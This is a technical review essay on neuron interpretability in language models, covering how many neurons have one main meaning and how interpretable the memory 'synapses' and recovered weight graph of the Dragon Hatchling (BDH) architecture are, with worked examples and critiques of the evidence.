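In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire asks whether individual neurons have one meaning. He helped produce some of the early evidence for polysemantic neurons, but now thinks researchers misread much of that evidence. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

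A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. A neuron that responds positively to legal terms and negatively to fruit would count as two clean poles, although it is one polysemantic neuron. Counting poles separately is reasonable because the two signs push the model in opposite directions and an inspector can easily tell them apart, but it gives a slightly higher figure than counting whole neurons would. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons would have two clean poles.

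The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, gives Cammarata's new explanation that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. If so, it has one meaning that people had missed. His other main explanation is that neurons extend their roles step by step during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This makes the combination less arbitrary, but someone who sees only that the neuron is active still can't tell which of these the text contains.

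Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is rough and changes with the threshold for weak activations, which tend to bring in related topics. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and some researchers are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the understood share of top models' workings below 0.01%. Hilton's figure is compatible with the 90%, because labeling most neurons would still leave almost all of their interactions unexplained.

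His colleagues have since published more systematic measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, so their results are only indirect evidence about dense models. They grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to which other parts of the network drove the neuron and which used its output. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the vast majority of their effect, but some were polysemantic.

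AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, because even a description as vague as "ships" would separate most passages about the Titanic from random text. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo, so the descriptions contain much of the information that the rest of the model uses from the neuron, at least when the neuron is strongly active.

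### What a neuron contributes

All of these descriptions start from the texts on which a neuron is active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what a neuron adds to the model's output. The work came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic.

A neuron's output weights are the same for every text, so it can only push the residual stream forward or backward along one line. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find out what a push along that line means. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Averaging these tables over many positions in many texts gives one linear map per layer, which translates a neuron's output weights into the words they promote.

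In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, neuron 2760 in layer 28 adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have almost nothing in common, and an automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't include "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

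They also tested two other objections to studying neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

The low rate of mixed contributions depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the standard J-lens weights all positions equally, including some that add noise to the average. What counts as a concept is also unclear. "John" could be the programmer's John or the evangelist, so "adds John" identifies the next word but not which person the model is representing.

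Knowing a neuron's contribution is also not enough for some purposes. Someone who uses a neuron to detect harmful text needs to know when it is active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detected such text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

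### The compressed layer with 150 sources per neuron

The experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues compressed a layer of the Sparse Transformer into a smaller dense layer seems to suggest the opposite. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's association, while only about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of each sparse neuron's. These numbers are consistent because the dense layer has eight times fewer neurons, so each one should be associated with about 20 × 8 = 160 sparse neurons.

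The figure of 150 measures breadth, and a neuron can have a main role as well as many minor ones. If one sparse neuron supplied 50% of a dense neuron's association and 149 others supplied 0.2% each, the 150 together would supply about 80%, but the dense neuron would still have one clear main role.

The measure probably also overstates how many concepts a neuron mixes. It records which sparse neurons are active when a dense neuron is, and eight sparse neurons are active on every token. Even an exact copy of one sparse neuron would therefore be associated with the seven others active at the same time, which change from token to token. Some of the mixing was real, though. The dense neuron that combined body parts, verbs and expressions of time had sources triggered by different words ("own", "they", "together" and "upon"), so those sources can't all be active on the same token. The dense neurons'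 weights also resembled a weighted average of their sources' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs.

Ordinary training may not produce the same mixing. The dense layer had to copy a fixed set of fine-grained neurons, whereas training on text doesn't fix in advance what a model represents. Cammarata reports that image models with less capacity learn coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated concepts in one neuron.

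The same paper also reports low AutoInterp scores for neurons in the ordinary dense models that Korznikov and colleagues trained for comparison. These models were not compressed from anything, so their scores conflict more directly with the claim that 90% of neurons have one main job. The difference could come from the models, which are tiny, or from the descriptions, which a fairly weak model wrote in one attempt. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. Its method splits each neuron's activations into several meanings and refines the descriptions against the neuron's real behavior. The refined descriptions predicted activations significantly better than single-pass descriptions did. But Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that polysemantic neurons are widespread. Tigges and colleagues would count a neuron with one dominant meaning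 and three weak ones as a success, while Liu and colleagues would call it polysemantic. Running the newer description methods on the small dense models would do much to settle whether the models or the descriptions explain the low scores.

### What an architecture would still have to add

The case for special architectures is weaker if most neurons in ordinary models already have a main function. Ordinary improvements sometimes make neurons readable by accident. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer design changes but the same size and data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost zero to 99–100%. Ordinary language models still lack three things, however.

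The first is exact sparsity. Tigges and colleagues found that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, but they left untouched a shared expert that is active on every token. Researchers posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted its neurons as well and found that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. They then measured how many neurons other models need per token to stay within the same 2.9%:

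| Dense model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the model grows, but the number rises about twentyfold. The Sparse Transformer uses at most 40 neurons per token, and its other neurons contribute exactly nothing. However, it is far smaller, and it is unknown how many neurons a gated model of 27 billion parameters would need. Accounting for one token in the largest Gemma 3 would require reading 286,000 activations, and would still miss whatever produces the remaining 2.9%. The 200 neurons for verb agreement don't contradict this, because they explain only the model's preference between two verb forms, not its whole prediction.

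The second is readable attention. RelP holds the attention pattern fixed, so a neuron's score leaves out its effect on which tokens later heads attend to. The tests of the resulting circuits also leave the attention heads running. A list of neurons can therefore include one for "Texas" without showing how the model moved that information from "Dallas" to the end of the question. The Sparse Transformer has the same gap because it uses ordinary attention.

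Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, because the stream has the greater need for compression and superposition in both places would create too much interference. This would explain how neurons can be fairly readable while many other representations look mixed. It would also mean that this readability doesn't extend to the model's stored state, because a transformer computes its stored keys and values from the residual stream. To make that state readable in the same way, an architecture would have to tie each entry to particular neurons.

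## Localized state and the synapses of the Dragon Hatchling model

The Dragon Hatchling (BDH) localizes its state in a memory that has one entry for every pair of neurons. In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) call each entry a synapse, by analogy with the brain, and report that one tracks mentions of currencies. The evidence for that synapse is fairly good, but it is much less clear how many others are readable or whether the model relies on the one they found. However, the version of BDH the researchers trained never stores these entries.

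### What a memory entry belongs to

Neither a KV cache nor an ordinary recurrent matrix ties its entries to neurons. BDH does, and it comes in two forms: an idealized one, with a memory matrix σ, and a trainable one called BDH-GPU, with a smaller matrix ρ. Their entries compare with the ordinary kinds of memory as follows:

| Memory | Each entry belongs to | Size as the text grows |
|---|---|---|
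| KV cache | one earlier token and one unnamed coordinate | grows |
| Ordinary recurrent matrix | two unnamed coordinates | fixed |
| σ in BDH | two neurons | fixed |
| ρ in BDH-GPU | one neuron and one unnamed coordinate | fixed |

Both BDH matrices count as localized state, but only σ has a neuron on each side.

Ordinary recurrent memory is partly readable. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) studied prompts such as "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", where a model has to identify Washington before it can answer. The study found representations of such intermediate concepts in the recurrent states of Mamba models, a family of recurrent language models. Whether editing these representations changed the answer depended on the task and on how and where the researchers made the edit. But this kind of reading relies on a decoding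 method and doesn't give any single entry a meaning. Localized state would let an inspector skip the decoder, provided that the neurons themselves are legible.

### From attention to synapses

BDH's memory follows from ordinary attention in a few steps. Suppose a layer compares the current query q with each earlier key k_τ and adds up the earlier values v_τ in proportion to the match, without the softmax that transformers use. Then

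output = Σ v_τ·(k_τ · q) = (Σ v_τ·k_τᵀ)·q.

The matrix in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so the model can keep it as a running total, like the recurrent layers described earlier. This is called linear attention.

BDH replaces both the key and the query with x, a vector of neuron activations, and replaces the value with y, the neuron activations that the layer below has produced. Both vectors have n coordinates, one per neuron, so the running total is an n-by-n matrix σ. The entry in row i and column j corresponds to neuron i of y and neuron j of x.

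Leaving out normalization, layer l handles each token in four steps:

x_l = x_(l−1) + ReLU(D_x·E·y_(l−1))

a_l = σ_l·x_l

y_l = ReLU(D_y·E·a_l) ⊙ x_l

σ_l ← (σ_l + y_(l−1)·x_lᵀ)·U

The matrix E compresses n activations into d numbers, and D_x and D_y expand d numbers back into n. The layer first uses the output of the layer below to determine which neurons to activate. Second, it uses those neurons to read the memory. Third, it turns the result into new activations and multiplies them by x, neuron by neuron (the symbol ⊙), so a neuron can be active in y only if it is also active in x. Fourth, it writes the current pairing into memory and applies U, which fades or rotates the memory's contents.

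The write y·xᵀ adds the product of two neurons' activations to each entry of the memory, so it adds nothing if either neuron is at zero. This resembles Hebb's rule in neuroscience, that neurons which fire together become more strongly connected. Only the memory follows this rule. Kosowski and colleagues trained the matrices E, D_x and D_y with ordinary backpropagation.

All layers share these three matrices, so a neuron has the same weights in every layer, with d numbers in each matrix. With d = 256, each neuron has 768 numbers, and a model with 32,768 neurons has about 25 million parameters. Each layer keeps its own σ, so identifying a synapse requires specifying a layer and two neurons. In the most general form of BDH, a fixed graph determines which pairs of neurons have a synapse, while in the trained version every pair has one.

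Using so many neurons also helps the memory work. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) explains that a matrix memory returns a stored value exactly only if the query doesn't overlap with any other stored key. Otherwise, the other values leak into the result in proportion to the overlap. If two unrelated tokens each activated a random 5% of 32,768 neurons, or about 1,640, they would share only about 82, so a read meant for one would include about 5% of the other's value. *From attention to synapses* (2026), a walkthrough from Pathway, the company where Kosowski and colleagues work, similarly says that linear attention in a small space would lose capacity.

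### One synapse over six tokens

Suppose the synapse between neuron i of y and neuron j of x starts at zero, and U multiplies every synapse's value by 0.9 at each token. Both neurons are active at strength 1 on the first token. On each of the next four, at least one is inactive, so the layer adds nothing to this synapse.

| Token | Added to the entry | Entry after applying U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
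| 2 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.59 |

The entry is now 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If neuron j fires at strength 2 on the sixth token, the read σ·x passes 0.59 × 2 = 1.18 to position i. The earlier pairing now favors neuron i, which becomes active again if the third step allows it. If neuron j doesn't fire on this token, the layer doesn't use the entry, whatever its value.

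An inspector who sees 0.59 learns that these two neurons were recently active together, but not when. A write of 1 five tokens ago and a write of 0.66 on the last token both leave 0.59. BDH therefore loses the position information that a KV cache keeps, but it records which neurons were involved.

(Pathway's walkthrough applies U only to the new write, in which case old entries would never fade. The equations in the original paper apply it to the whole matrix, as here.)

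Rotation makes the entries of σ harder to interpret directly. In this variant, which uses a common position-encoding method called RoPE, U pairs the x neurons and rotates the two columns of each pair into each other. With a rotation of 30 degrees per token, a write of 1 becomes 0.87 after one step, 0 after three, and −0.87 after five, while the rest moves into the partner's column. An entry can therefore be negative even though BDH's neurons never have negative activations, and part of its value can come from the partner neuron. The effect is small for neurons that rotate slowly and large for those that rotate fast. Kosowski and colleagues attribute the negative entries to the rotation and discarded them before using σ to draw a graph of neuron connections.

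### The matrix that BDH-GPU never stores

With 32,768 neurons, σ has about 1.07 billion entries in every layer, more than 40 times the number of parameters in the entire model. BDH-GPU avoids storing it with a simple rearrangement. After reading σ·x, the layer immediately multiplies the result by E. Since

E·(σ·x) = (E·σ)·x,

it can store the product ρ = E·σ instead. This matrix has only 256 × 32,768 entries, about 8.4 million per layer. Each column still belongs to one x neuron. The 256 numbers in the column, however, are a compressed mixture of everything that neuron has been paired with, and they have no names.

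An inspector can't work backwards from ρ to σ, because 256 numbers are too few to determine 32,768. They have to record the activations of both layers at every token and add up all the writes again:

σ_(t−1) = Σ y_τ·x_τᵀ·U^(t−τ), summed over all earlier tokens τ.

This is how Kosowski and colleagues obtained the synapses they studied. Pathway's walkthrough describes the graph as never present in memory but "recoverable for analysis", which is accurate as long as the activations were kept.

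Pathway's *BDH Explainer* attributes the model's interpretability to its architecture rather than to post-hoc explanation. This is true of the neurons, because the model computes with x and y and an inspector can read both directly. It is less clear for the synapses. Rebuilding them takes a fixed formula and no second trained model, so the result can't vary with a random seed as the features of a sparse autoencoder can. But the rebuilt σ fails the causal test that Gao and colleagues set for built-in interpretability, because it is a copy made for the inspector and changing it doesn't affect the model.

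The copy also contains distinctions that the model has lost. Suppose E compressed two y neurons into one number by adding them. A text that paired neuron j with the first neuron and a text that paired it with the second would give different synapses but the same ρ, and the model would treat the two texts identically from then on. In the real model, thousands of neurons share 256 dimensions, much as the three colors shared two in the earlier example of superposition. A single strong pairing may still be distinguishable, but many at once will interfere with each other.

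BDH-GPU also rescales E·y to a standard size before storing it, so a token with weak activity in y adds as much to the stored state as one with strong activity, even though it barely changes the rebuilt σ. In the paper's published code, the stored value also includes the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, while the formula for σ counts only the layer directly below. A rebuilt synapse is therefore an exact record of which neurons were active together, but only an approximate record of what the model stored. "Native" describes BDH's neurons well, but "computed from native parts" would be a more accurate description of its synapses.

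### Sparse neurons, millions of synapses

BDH has no TopK gate, and Kosowski and colleagues switched off the usual penalty on activity, so its zeros come from ReLU alone. They report that about 5% of neurons are active on a typical token, but the figure refers to y in the paper's introduction and to x in the description of the implementation. The difference matters because y is always at least as sparse as x in the same layer, so if the figure refers to y, x could be much denser than 5%. In the equations above, x can only gain active neurons from one layer to the next. The only outside figure, roughly 3–8% per layer for both vectors, comes from *BDH Neural Pathfinding*, an undated project dashboard for a BDH model that finds routes on a grid.

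If 5% of neurons are active on each side of the write, a model with 32,768 neurons changes about 1,638 × 1,638, or 2.7 million, synapses in each layer on every token. This is only 0.25% of the matrix, but it is still too many for anyone to read one by one. In the Sparse Transformer, with eight active neurons per layer, the same calculation would give 64 pairs. At a fixed activity rate, the number of changed synapses grows with the square of the number of neurons. The largest BDH in the paper's scaling experiment has about a million neurons, so at 5% activity it would change about 2.7 billion synapses per layer on every token.

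These 2.7 million changes are far from independent, because they all follow from the activations of about 3,300 neurons. On any single token, the synapses therefore contain no information that the neurons lack. They do add a record that accumulates over time, in which an entry grows only when two particular neurons are active together.

The number of active neurons also depends on how predictable the text is. Kosowski and colleagues showed this by training a separate four-layer model with 65,536 neurons on an artificial task. Each sequence opened with the same 13 letters, followed by a random eight-letter word repeated eight times. The model can't predict the word the first time but can copy it afterwards. In the second layer, 4.0–7.5% of the y neurons were active while the model was memorizing the word, compared with about 2.5% during the repetitions. The drop was largest in the slowly rotating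 half of the neurons.

This property is useful to an inspector because it suggests that the memory changes most when there is something new to store. However, the model was trained only on this task, and even its quiet phase involves 1,600 neurons. The experiment doesn't establish how closely activity follows novelty in ordinary text.

### The currency synapse

The researchers looked for readable synapses in a BDH-GPU model with 49,152 neurons, eight layers and about 38 million parameters. They had trained it on European Parliament transcripts in English paired with Spanish, Portuguese and French. The model reads raw bytes, so even a short word takes several tokens. They rebuilt σ for one of the four attention heads in the fifth layer and searched it for entries whose values separated sentences that contain a concept from sentences that don't.

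The search found a few such entries, including a "currency synapse" and a "country synapse", whose values jump right after the relevant words. The currency synapse rises after both "British Pound" and "livre sterling", which have no word in common, so it can't just be detecting one string of letters. The changes tend to be small when the model processes the translation of a sentence it has just read, which fits the finding that predictable text activates fewer neurons. The paper gives examples of the bilingual response but does not test it separately.

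The researchers also ran a statistical test on the currency synapse. ChatGPT wrote 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that didn't mention currencies. Of the 2,500 possible pairs of one currency sentence and one politics sentence, the synapse had the higher value for the currency sentence in U = 2,368, or 94.7%. If the synapse's values were unrelated to which set a sentence came from, a result this strong would have a probability below 10⁻¹⁴.

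The paper also gives a rank-biserial correlation of 0.86, a measure that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no association. The usual formula gives a slightly higher number:

2 × 2,368/2,500 − 1 = 0.89.

The paper does not explain the difference, but either value means a strong association.

The currency synapse distinguishes these two kinds of sentence, and the result is unlikely to be a lucky find from a large search. The researchers picked the synapse first, then generated the 100 sentences to confirm it. A layer of this model has 49,152², or about 2.4 billion, pairs of neurons. Even if the researchers had tried every pair on these same sentences, the chance of one doing this well by luck would be at most about 0.00002.

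### From one synapse to a readable memory

The test is weaker as evidence that the synapse stands only for currencies. The contrast sentences are about politics in general, so a synapse that responded to money, prices, budgets or trade would also have passed. Harder contrasts would include a debate about the EU budget that names no currency, or a sentence about a pound of butter. Recording the synapse over a large random sample of text would also help show what else raises its value. The BDH test also doesn't rule out that hundreds of other synapses separate the same sentences, a problem that Mankash and colleagues' specificity score was meant to detect.

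It is also unclear whether the synapse is more readable than the two neurons it connects. It could be if, for example, one neuron responds to currencies and weights and the other to currencies and countries. They are then active together only for currencies, so the synapse has a cleaner meaning than either neuron. But if one of the neurons already responds only to currencies, the synapse adds little except a memory of past activity. The paper plots the activity of both neurons next to the synapse for an example but doesn't compare how well each separates the 100 sentences. Running the same search on pairs of neurons in an ordinary transformer would be a useful control, since a search over billions of pairs could find a good detector by chance in any model.

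The most important missing evidence is a count of how many synapses are readable. Korznikov and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of their models, which gives an estimate for the typical neuron. Kosowski and colleagues instead looked for synapses that fit two concepts they had chosen in advance, both very common in parliamentary debates. Finding two such synapses among the 2.4 billion pairs in a layer doesn't show whether the memory is largely readable or almost entirely unreadable.

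Pathway's more recent claims go well beyond this evidence. *What emerges in trained BDH models* (August 2026) states that "individual synapses in BDH-GPU encode semantic concepts, not tokens". It calls this property statistically verified and cites p < 10⁻¹⁴, but that number comes from testing only the currency synapse. The p-value measures how unlikely the result would be by chance, and it would be just as small if the synapse also responded to ten other things. The page also says the synapse reacts to all mentions of currencies, although 132 of the 2,500 comparisons did not favor the currency sentence. The original paper's summary of results is more careful and limits the interpretation of individual synapses to "some basic features", but its abstract also claims to demonstrate monosemanticity.

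The Dragon Hatchling researchers didn't run a causal test either. They watched the currency synapse rise but didn't change it to see whether the translation changed. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) describes a causal test on other recurrent models, hybrids that were given prompts in which they had to look up an entry in a dictionary. The researchers ran two prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the recurrent state of three layers from the first run into the second, and let the second run process its own last token. In 99% of cases, the model then looked up the entry requested in the first prompt. Copying the states of other groups of layers never had this effect, and neither did replacing only the last input to the three layers. The recurrent state of those layers therefore determined what the model retrieved.

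That experiment moved the whole state of three layers, so it didn't identify individual entries. BDH should allow a finer test. The currency synapse isn't stored, but its contribution to ρ is the synapse's value multiplied by the 256 numbers that E assigns to its y neuron. After the model has read "the pound fell sharply", researchers could subtract this contribution from the column of the synapse's x neuron and check whether the model becomes less likely to produce a currency word. As a control, they could subtract the contribution of an equally large synapse unrelated to money. Because millions of entries change on every token, removing only one might well have no effect, and the researchers might need to remove a group. Whether or not the model's predictions changed, the result would be far more informative than another correlation.

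### Performance and outside tests

BDH performs reasonably well at the sizes tested so far, which matters because readable memory is of limited use in a model that performs badly. Kosowski and colleagues report comparing it with transformers in the style of GPT-2 (2019) at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Their main comparison trained models of 25 to 800 million parameters on English–Polish and English–Czech parliamentary text. Each model trained on 1.2 billion bytes, about three passes over the data. The researchers tuned one transformer setting (dropout, which guards against overfitting) separately for each size, while they enlarged BDH only by adding neurons.

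*The Dragon Hatchling* reports in its abstract that BDH rivals the transformer, but in the caption of its results graph it claims a match at every size only for an extended variant, BDH-GPU′, which adds more gates and combines the predictions of all layers. The synapse results come from plain BDH-GPU. The strongest performance claim and the evidence for readable memory therefore concern different models, although the two are closely related and the readings may well carry over.

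The comparison measures only how well the models predict the next byte, not how reliably BDH can look up a fact from earlier in a text. Recall is a reasonable concern because BDH has no cache to fall back on. However, the zero that Afendulev and colleagues measured for the recurrent state alone doesn't directly apply to BDH, since they point out that models relying entirely on such a state retain at least partial recall on similar tasks. Kosowski and colleagues estimate that each layer can distinguish between √n and n facts, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For n = 32,768 neurons, that is about 180 to 33,000 facts. Although BDH has no fixed limit on input length, they also found that old entries have to fade in long texts, because the accumulated noise otherwise overwhelms the model.

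Independent work has so far confirmed only that BDH can be trained. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) describes a 25.3-million-parameter model trained on 100 million bytes of Polish. Its loss fell from 5.6, about the level of guessing uniformly among 256 possible bytes, to 1.41, about the level of guessing uniformly among four. The model writes grammatically plausible Polish. The author didn't train a transformer on the same data or look for synapses. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, one reader of *The Dragon Hatchling* reports adapting the design to small images and reaching 79.5% accuracy, against about 74% for a small vision transformer. That experiment didn't test language or memory. Pathway's follow-up, *BDH-CQ* (2026), applies a related design to visual puzzles.

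In the same discussion, the BDH researchers wrote that they planned to release notebooks with the synapse experiments. As of August 2026, CodeSOTA described the official code as a minimal model with a training script. CodeSOTA regards the paper's synapse results as compelling probes, but not as a full benchmark against sparse autoencoders or circuit analysis. It recommends that anyone repeating them choose the concepts in advance, include negative controls, and train several models from different random seeds. Training several models would be especially informative because the paper describes the currency synapse in one trained model, and it is unknown whether a second model trained on the same transcripts would develop one too.

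## The graph recovered from a model's weights

The Dragon Hatchling (BDH) has synapses that change with every token, but it also has connections between neurons that stay fixed after training. Kosowski and colleagues computed these fixed connections from the weights and found that the strongest ones form a network with clusters. This finding looks fairly solid, but it is much less certain that the clusters correspond to anything the model does, or that the model could run on the strong connections alone.

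### Neurons as nodes, weights as edges

A recoverable graph has neurons as its nodes, and the weight of each edge comes from the model's own parameters or state. In BDH, the edge from neuron j to neuron i measures how strongly activity in j pushes i to become active in the next layer. The signal passes through a narrow middle space of 256 numbers. Neuron j writes to this space with its column of the encoder E, and neuron i reads from it with its row of the decoder D_x. Multiplying the two lists of 256 weights entry by entry and adding up the products gives the weight of the edge. For all pairs at once, this is the matrix

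G = D_x·E.

All layers share these matrices, so one graph describes every layer. In a discussion on Hugging Face, Kosowski and colleagues recommend training BDH-GPU in the usual way and computing the graph afterwards. Multiplying the output weights of one MLP by the input weights of the next would give a similar graph for an ordinary transformer. But each layer would have its own set of neurons, and the product would leave out the attention step between the two MLPs.

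A feature of such a graph reflects the model rather than the plotting method only if it remains after rewriting the model in an equivalent form. It also shouldn't appear when the same steps are applied to random numbers.

The numbers in the middle space have no fixed meaning, so the edges shouldn't depend on how a particular model happens to arrange them. Suppose the middle space has only two dimensions, neuron j writes with (1, 1) and neuron i reads with (3, 0). The edge has a weight of 3·1 + 0·1 = 3. Rotating the space by 90 degrees turns the two lists into (−1, 1) and (0, 3), and the weight is still 0·(−1) + 3·1 = 3. In general, a rotation R turns E into R·E and D_x into D_x·Rᵀ. Since Rᵀ·R is the identity matrix, the two changes cancel in the product. (BDH-GPU also subtracts the average of the 256 numbers, so its outputs stay the same only under rotations that preserve this average. G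 stays the same under all of them.)

The same trick doesn't work on the neurons themselves, because ReLU treats each one separately. If two neurons receive inputs of 1 and −1, ReLU returns 1 and 0. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives about 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so the rotated network computes something else. Neurons are the natural nodes of the graph because they can be renumbered, but not mixed, without changing what the network computes.

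### From a billion entries to 46,820 edges

Kosowski and colleagues trained a 24-million-parameter model with 32,768 neurons five times, with different random seeds. At this size G has about 1.07 billion entries, as many as σ in one layer. The neurons belong to four attention heads of 8,192 each, so the researchers split G into 16 blocks, one for each pair of a sending and a receiving head. They examined one block of one model in detail, which they chose as representative. It connects the neurons of a single head to each other and has about 67 million entries. (Pathway's summary of August 2026 gives 8,192 as the size of the whole model, but it is the size of this head.)

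Hardly any of these entries are exactly zero, but most probably mean very little. With only 256 dimensions for 8,192 neurons, the lists of weights can't all be perpendicular, so two neurons with no learned connection still get a small weight. For random lists, the typical overlap is about 1/√256 of the maximum, or one sixteenth.

To separate signal from noise, the researchers started from what they expected the distribution of entries to combine: real positive connections, real negative connections, noise that is positive as often as negative, and a learned offset, mostly negative, that helps ReLU remove the noise. Only the real positive connections should produce many large positive entries, so the researchers compared the positive and negative sides of the histogram. For example, if 100 entries lie near +1.2 and 40 near −1.2, symmetric noise could explain 40 of the positive entries but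 not the other 60.

In the chosen block, the positive excess starts to dominate at about 1.2. The researchers set every entry below this threshold to zero and kept 46,820 edges, which is 0.07% of all possible pairs, or about 5.7 per neuron. They explicitly call it a hypothesis that the large positive entries carry the signal.

In each of the five models, 12 of the 16 blocks fitted the expected pattern. This agreement between seeds suggests that the heavy positive tail does not depend on one training run. In each model, the four exceptions share one sending head, whose weights had no such tail and seemed to carry inhibition. The researchers set these heads aside because they could not convincingly distinguish real negative connections from the learned offset. They did find clusters among the strongly negative entries of their chosen block, but the graph they describe in detail contains only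 positive edges, so it does not show whether a neuron excited by several others is also being inhibited.

The weak entries may also matter a good deal in total. If 5% of the head's neurons are active, a receiving neuron has about 410 active inputs from this head, of which on average only 0.3 come through one of the 46,820 strong edges. Suppose all activations are 1 and the weak entries have random signs and a typical size of 0.2. Their sum would then have a typical magnitude of about √410 × 0.2, or 4, more than three times the weight of an edge at the threshold. This estimate may overstate the problem, because the neurons in a cluster probably tend to be active together, and the offset and ReLU may remove much of the noise.

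Running the model with only the strong edges would settle this, but Kosowski and colleagues report no such run. *BDH vs Linear-Attention Baselines*, an outside replication on Hugging Face, compares only prediction losses. It reports a lower loss for BDH than for four other architectures at 25 to 100 million parameters, which is encouraging for the architecture but irrelevant to the graph. For now, the 46,820 edges are a map of the strongest connections and not a smaller working version of the model. (A model trained with most of its weights at exactly zero doesn't need a cut-off of this kind.)

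### Clusters and Newman modularity

There is a theoretical reason to expect clusters. Suppose a neuron's input starts at −1.5 and each active neighbor adds 1. The neuron stays inactive with one active neighbor, when its input is −0.5, and becomes active with two, when its input is 0.5. Such a network passes on signals that several neighbors share and drops isolated ones, which works best if neurons that tend to be active together also have many connections in common. Kosowski and colleagues proved a version of this for random projections into the middle space.

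They measured clustering with Newman modularity, usually written Q. It is the share of edges that fall inside groups, minus the share that would do so if someone rewired the edges at random while each node kept its number of edges. In a graph with m edges,

Q = Σ [e_c/m − (k_c/2m)²], summed over all groups c,

where e_c is the number of edges inside group c and k_c is the total number of edge ends attached to its nodes.

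Take two triangles joined by a single edge. There are seven edges, and six of them lie inside a triangle. The nodes of each triangle have 2, 2 and 3 edges, which makes 7 of the 14 edge ends. Treating each triangle as a group gives

Q = 6/7 − (7/14)² − (7/14)² = 0.36.

A bad grouping scores much lower. If the two nodes at the ends of the joining edge form one group and each remaining pair forms its own, only three of the seven edges fall within groups and Q is 0.08. Putting all six nodes in one group gives exactly 0.

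The modularity of a graph is the highest Q that any grouping of its nodes gives. A graph with 8,192 nodes has too many groupings to try them all, so the researchers used the Louvain algorithm, which improves a grouping step by step, and kept the best of five runs. A better grouping may exist, so their values are lower bounds. The algorithm also finds some clusters in random graphs, so a positive Q alone is weak evidence of modular structure.

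The researchers compared BDH's graph with two baselines that had the same number of edges. The first was an ordinary random graph, and the second was the product of two random matrices with the same narrow middle space, thresholded to match the edge count. The second baseline is more demanding because a narrow middle space creates some structure by itself. Two neurons that happen to read from it in similar ways receive edges from many of the same senders.

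BDH's graph was more modular than both baselines, and this doesn't depend on the exact threshold. Its modularity rose slightly as the threshold fell from 1.2 to about 1.0. It then stayed almost constant until the graph had well over a million edges, more than 20 times as many as at 1.2, while the modularity of both baselines quickly fell to zero. BDH's higher modularity is the best-supported claim about the recovered graph. However, neither baseline is a trained network of another kind. Until someone applies the same steps to a transformer's weights, it is unclear whether the clusters come from BDH's design or from training in general.

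### Heavy tails and power laws

A neuron's degree in the weight graph is its number of edges. Kosowski and colleagues found that the degrees have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which many neurons have few edges and a few have very many. The numbers of incoming and outgoing edges both follow this pattern, although one distribution is more concentrated than the other.

They found a similar pattern in a graph drawn from BDH's state. They took the rebuilt matrix σ in which they had found the currency synapse, kept only entries above a small positive threshold, and counted each neuron's edges. Unlike the weight graph, this one depends on the text the model has just processed.

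Pathway lists a power-law degree distribution among the properties of trained BDH models and compares their structure with that of the brain and the World Wide Web. In a power law, the number of nodes with k edges is proportional to k^(−γ). With γ = 2.5, nodes with 20 edges are about 5.7 times rarer than nodes with 10, and nodes with 200 are about 5.7 times rarer than nodes with 100. The ratio is the same at every scale, so researchers call such networks scale-free.

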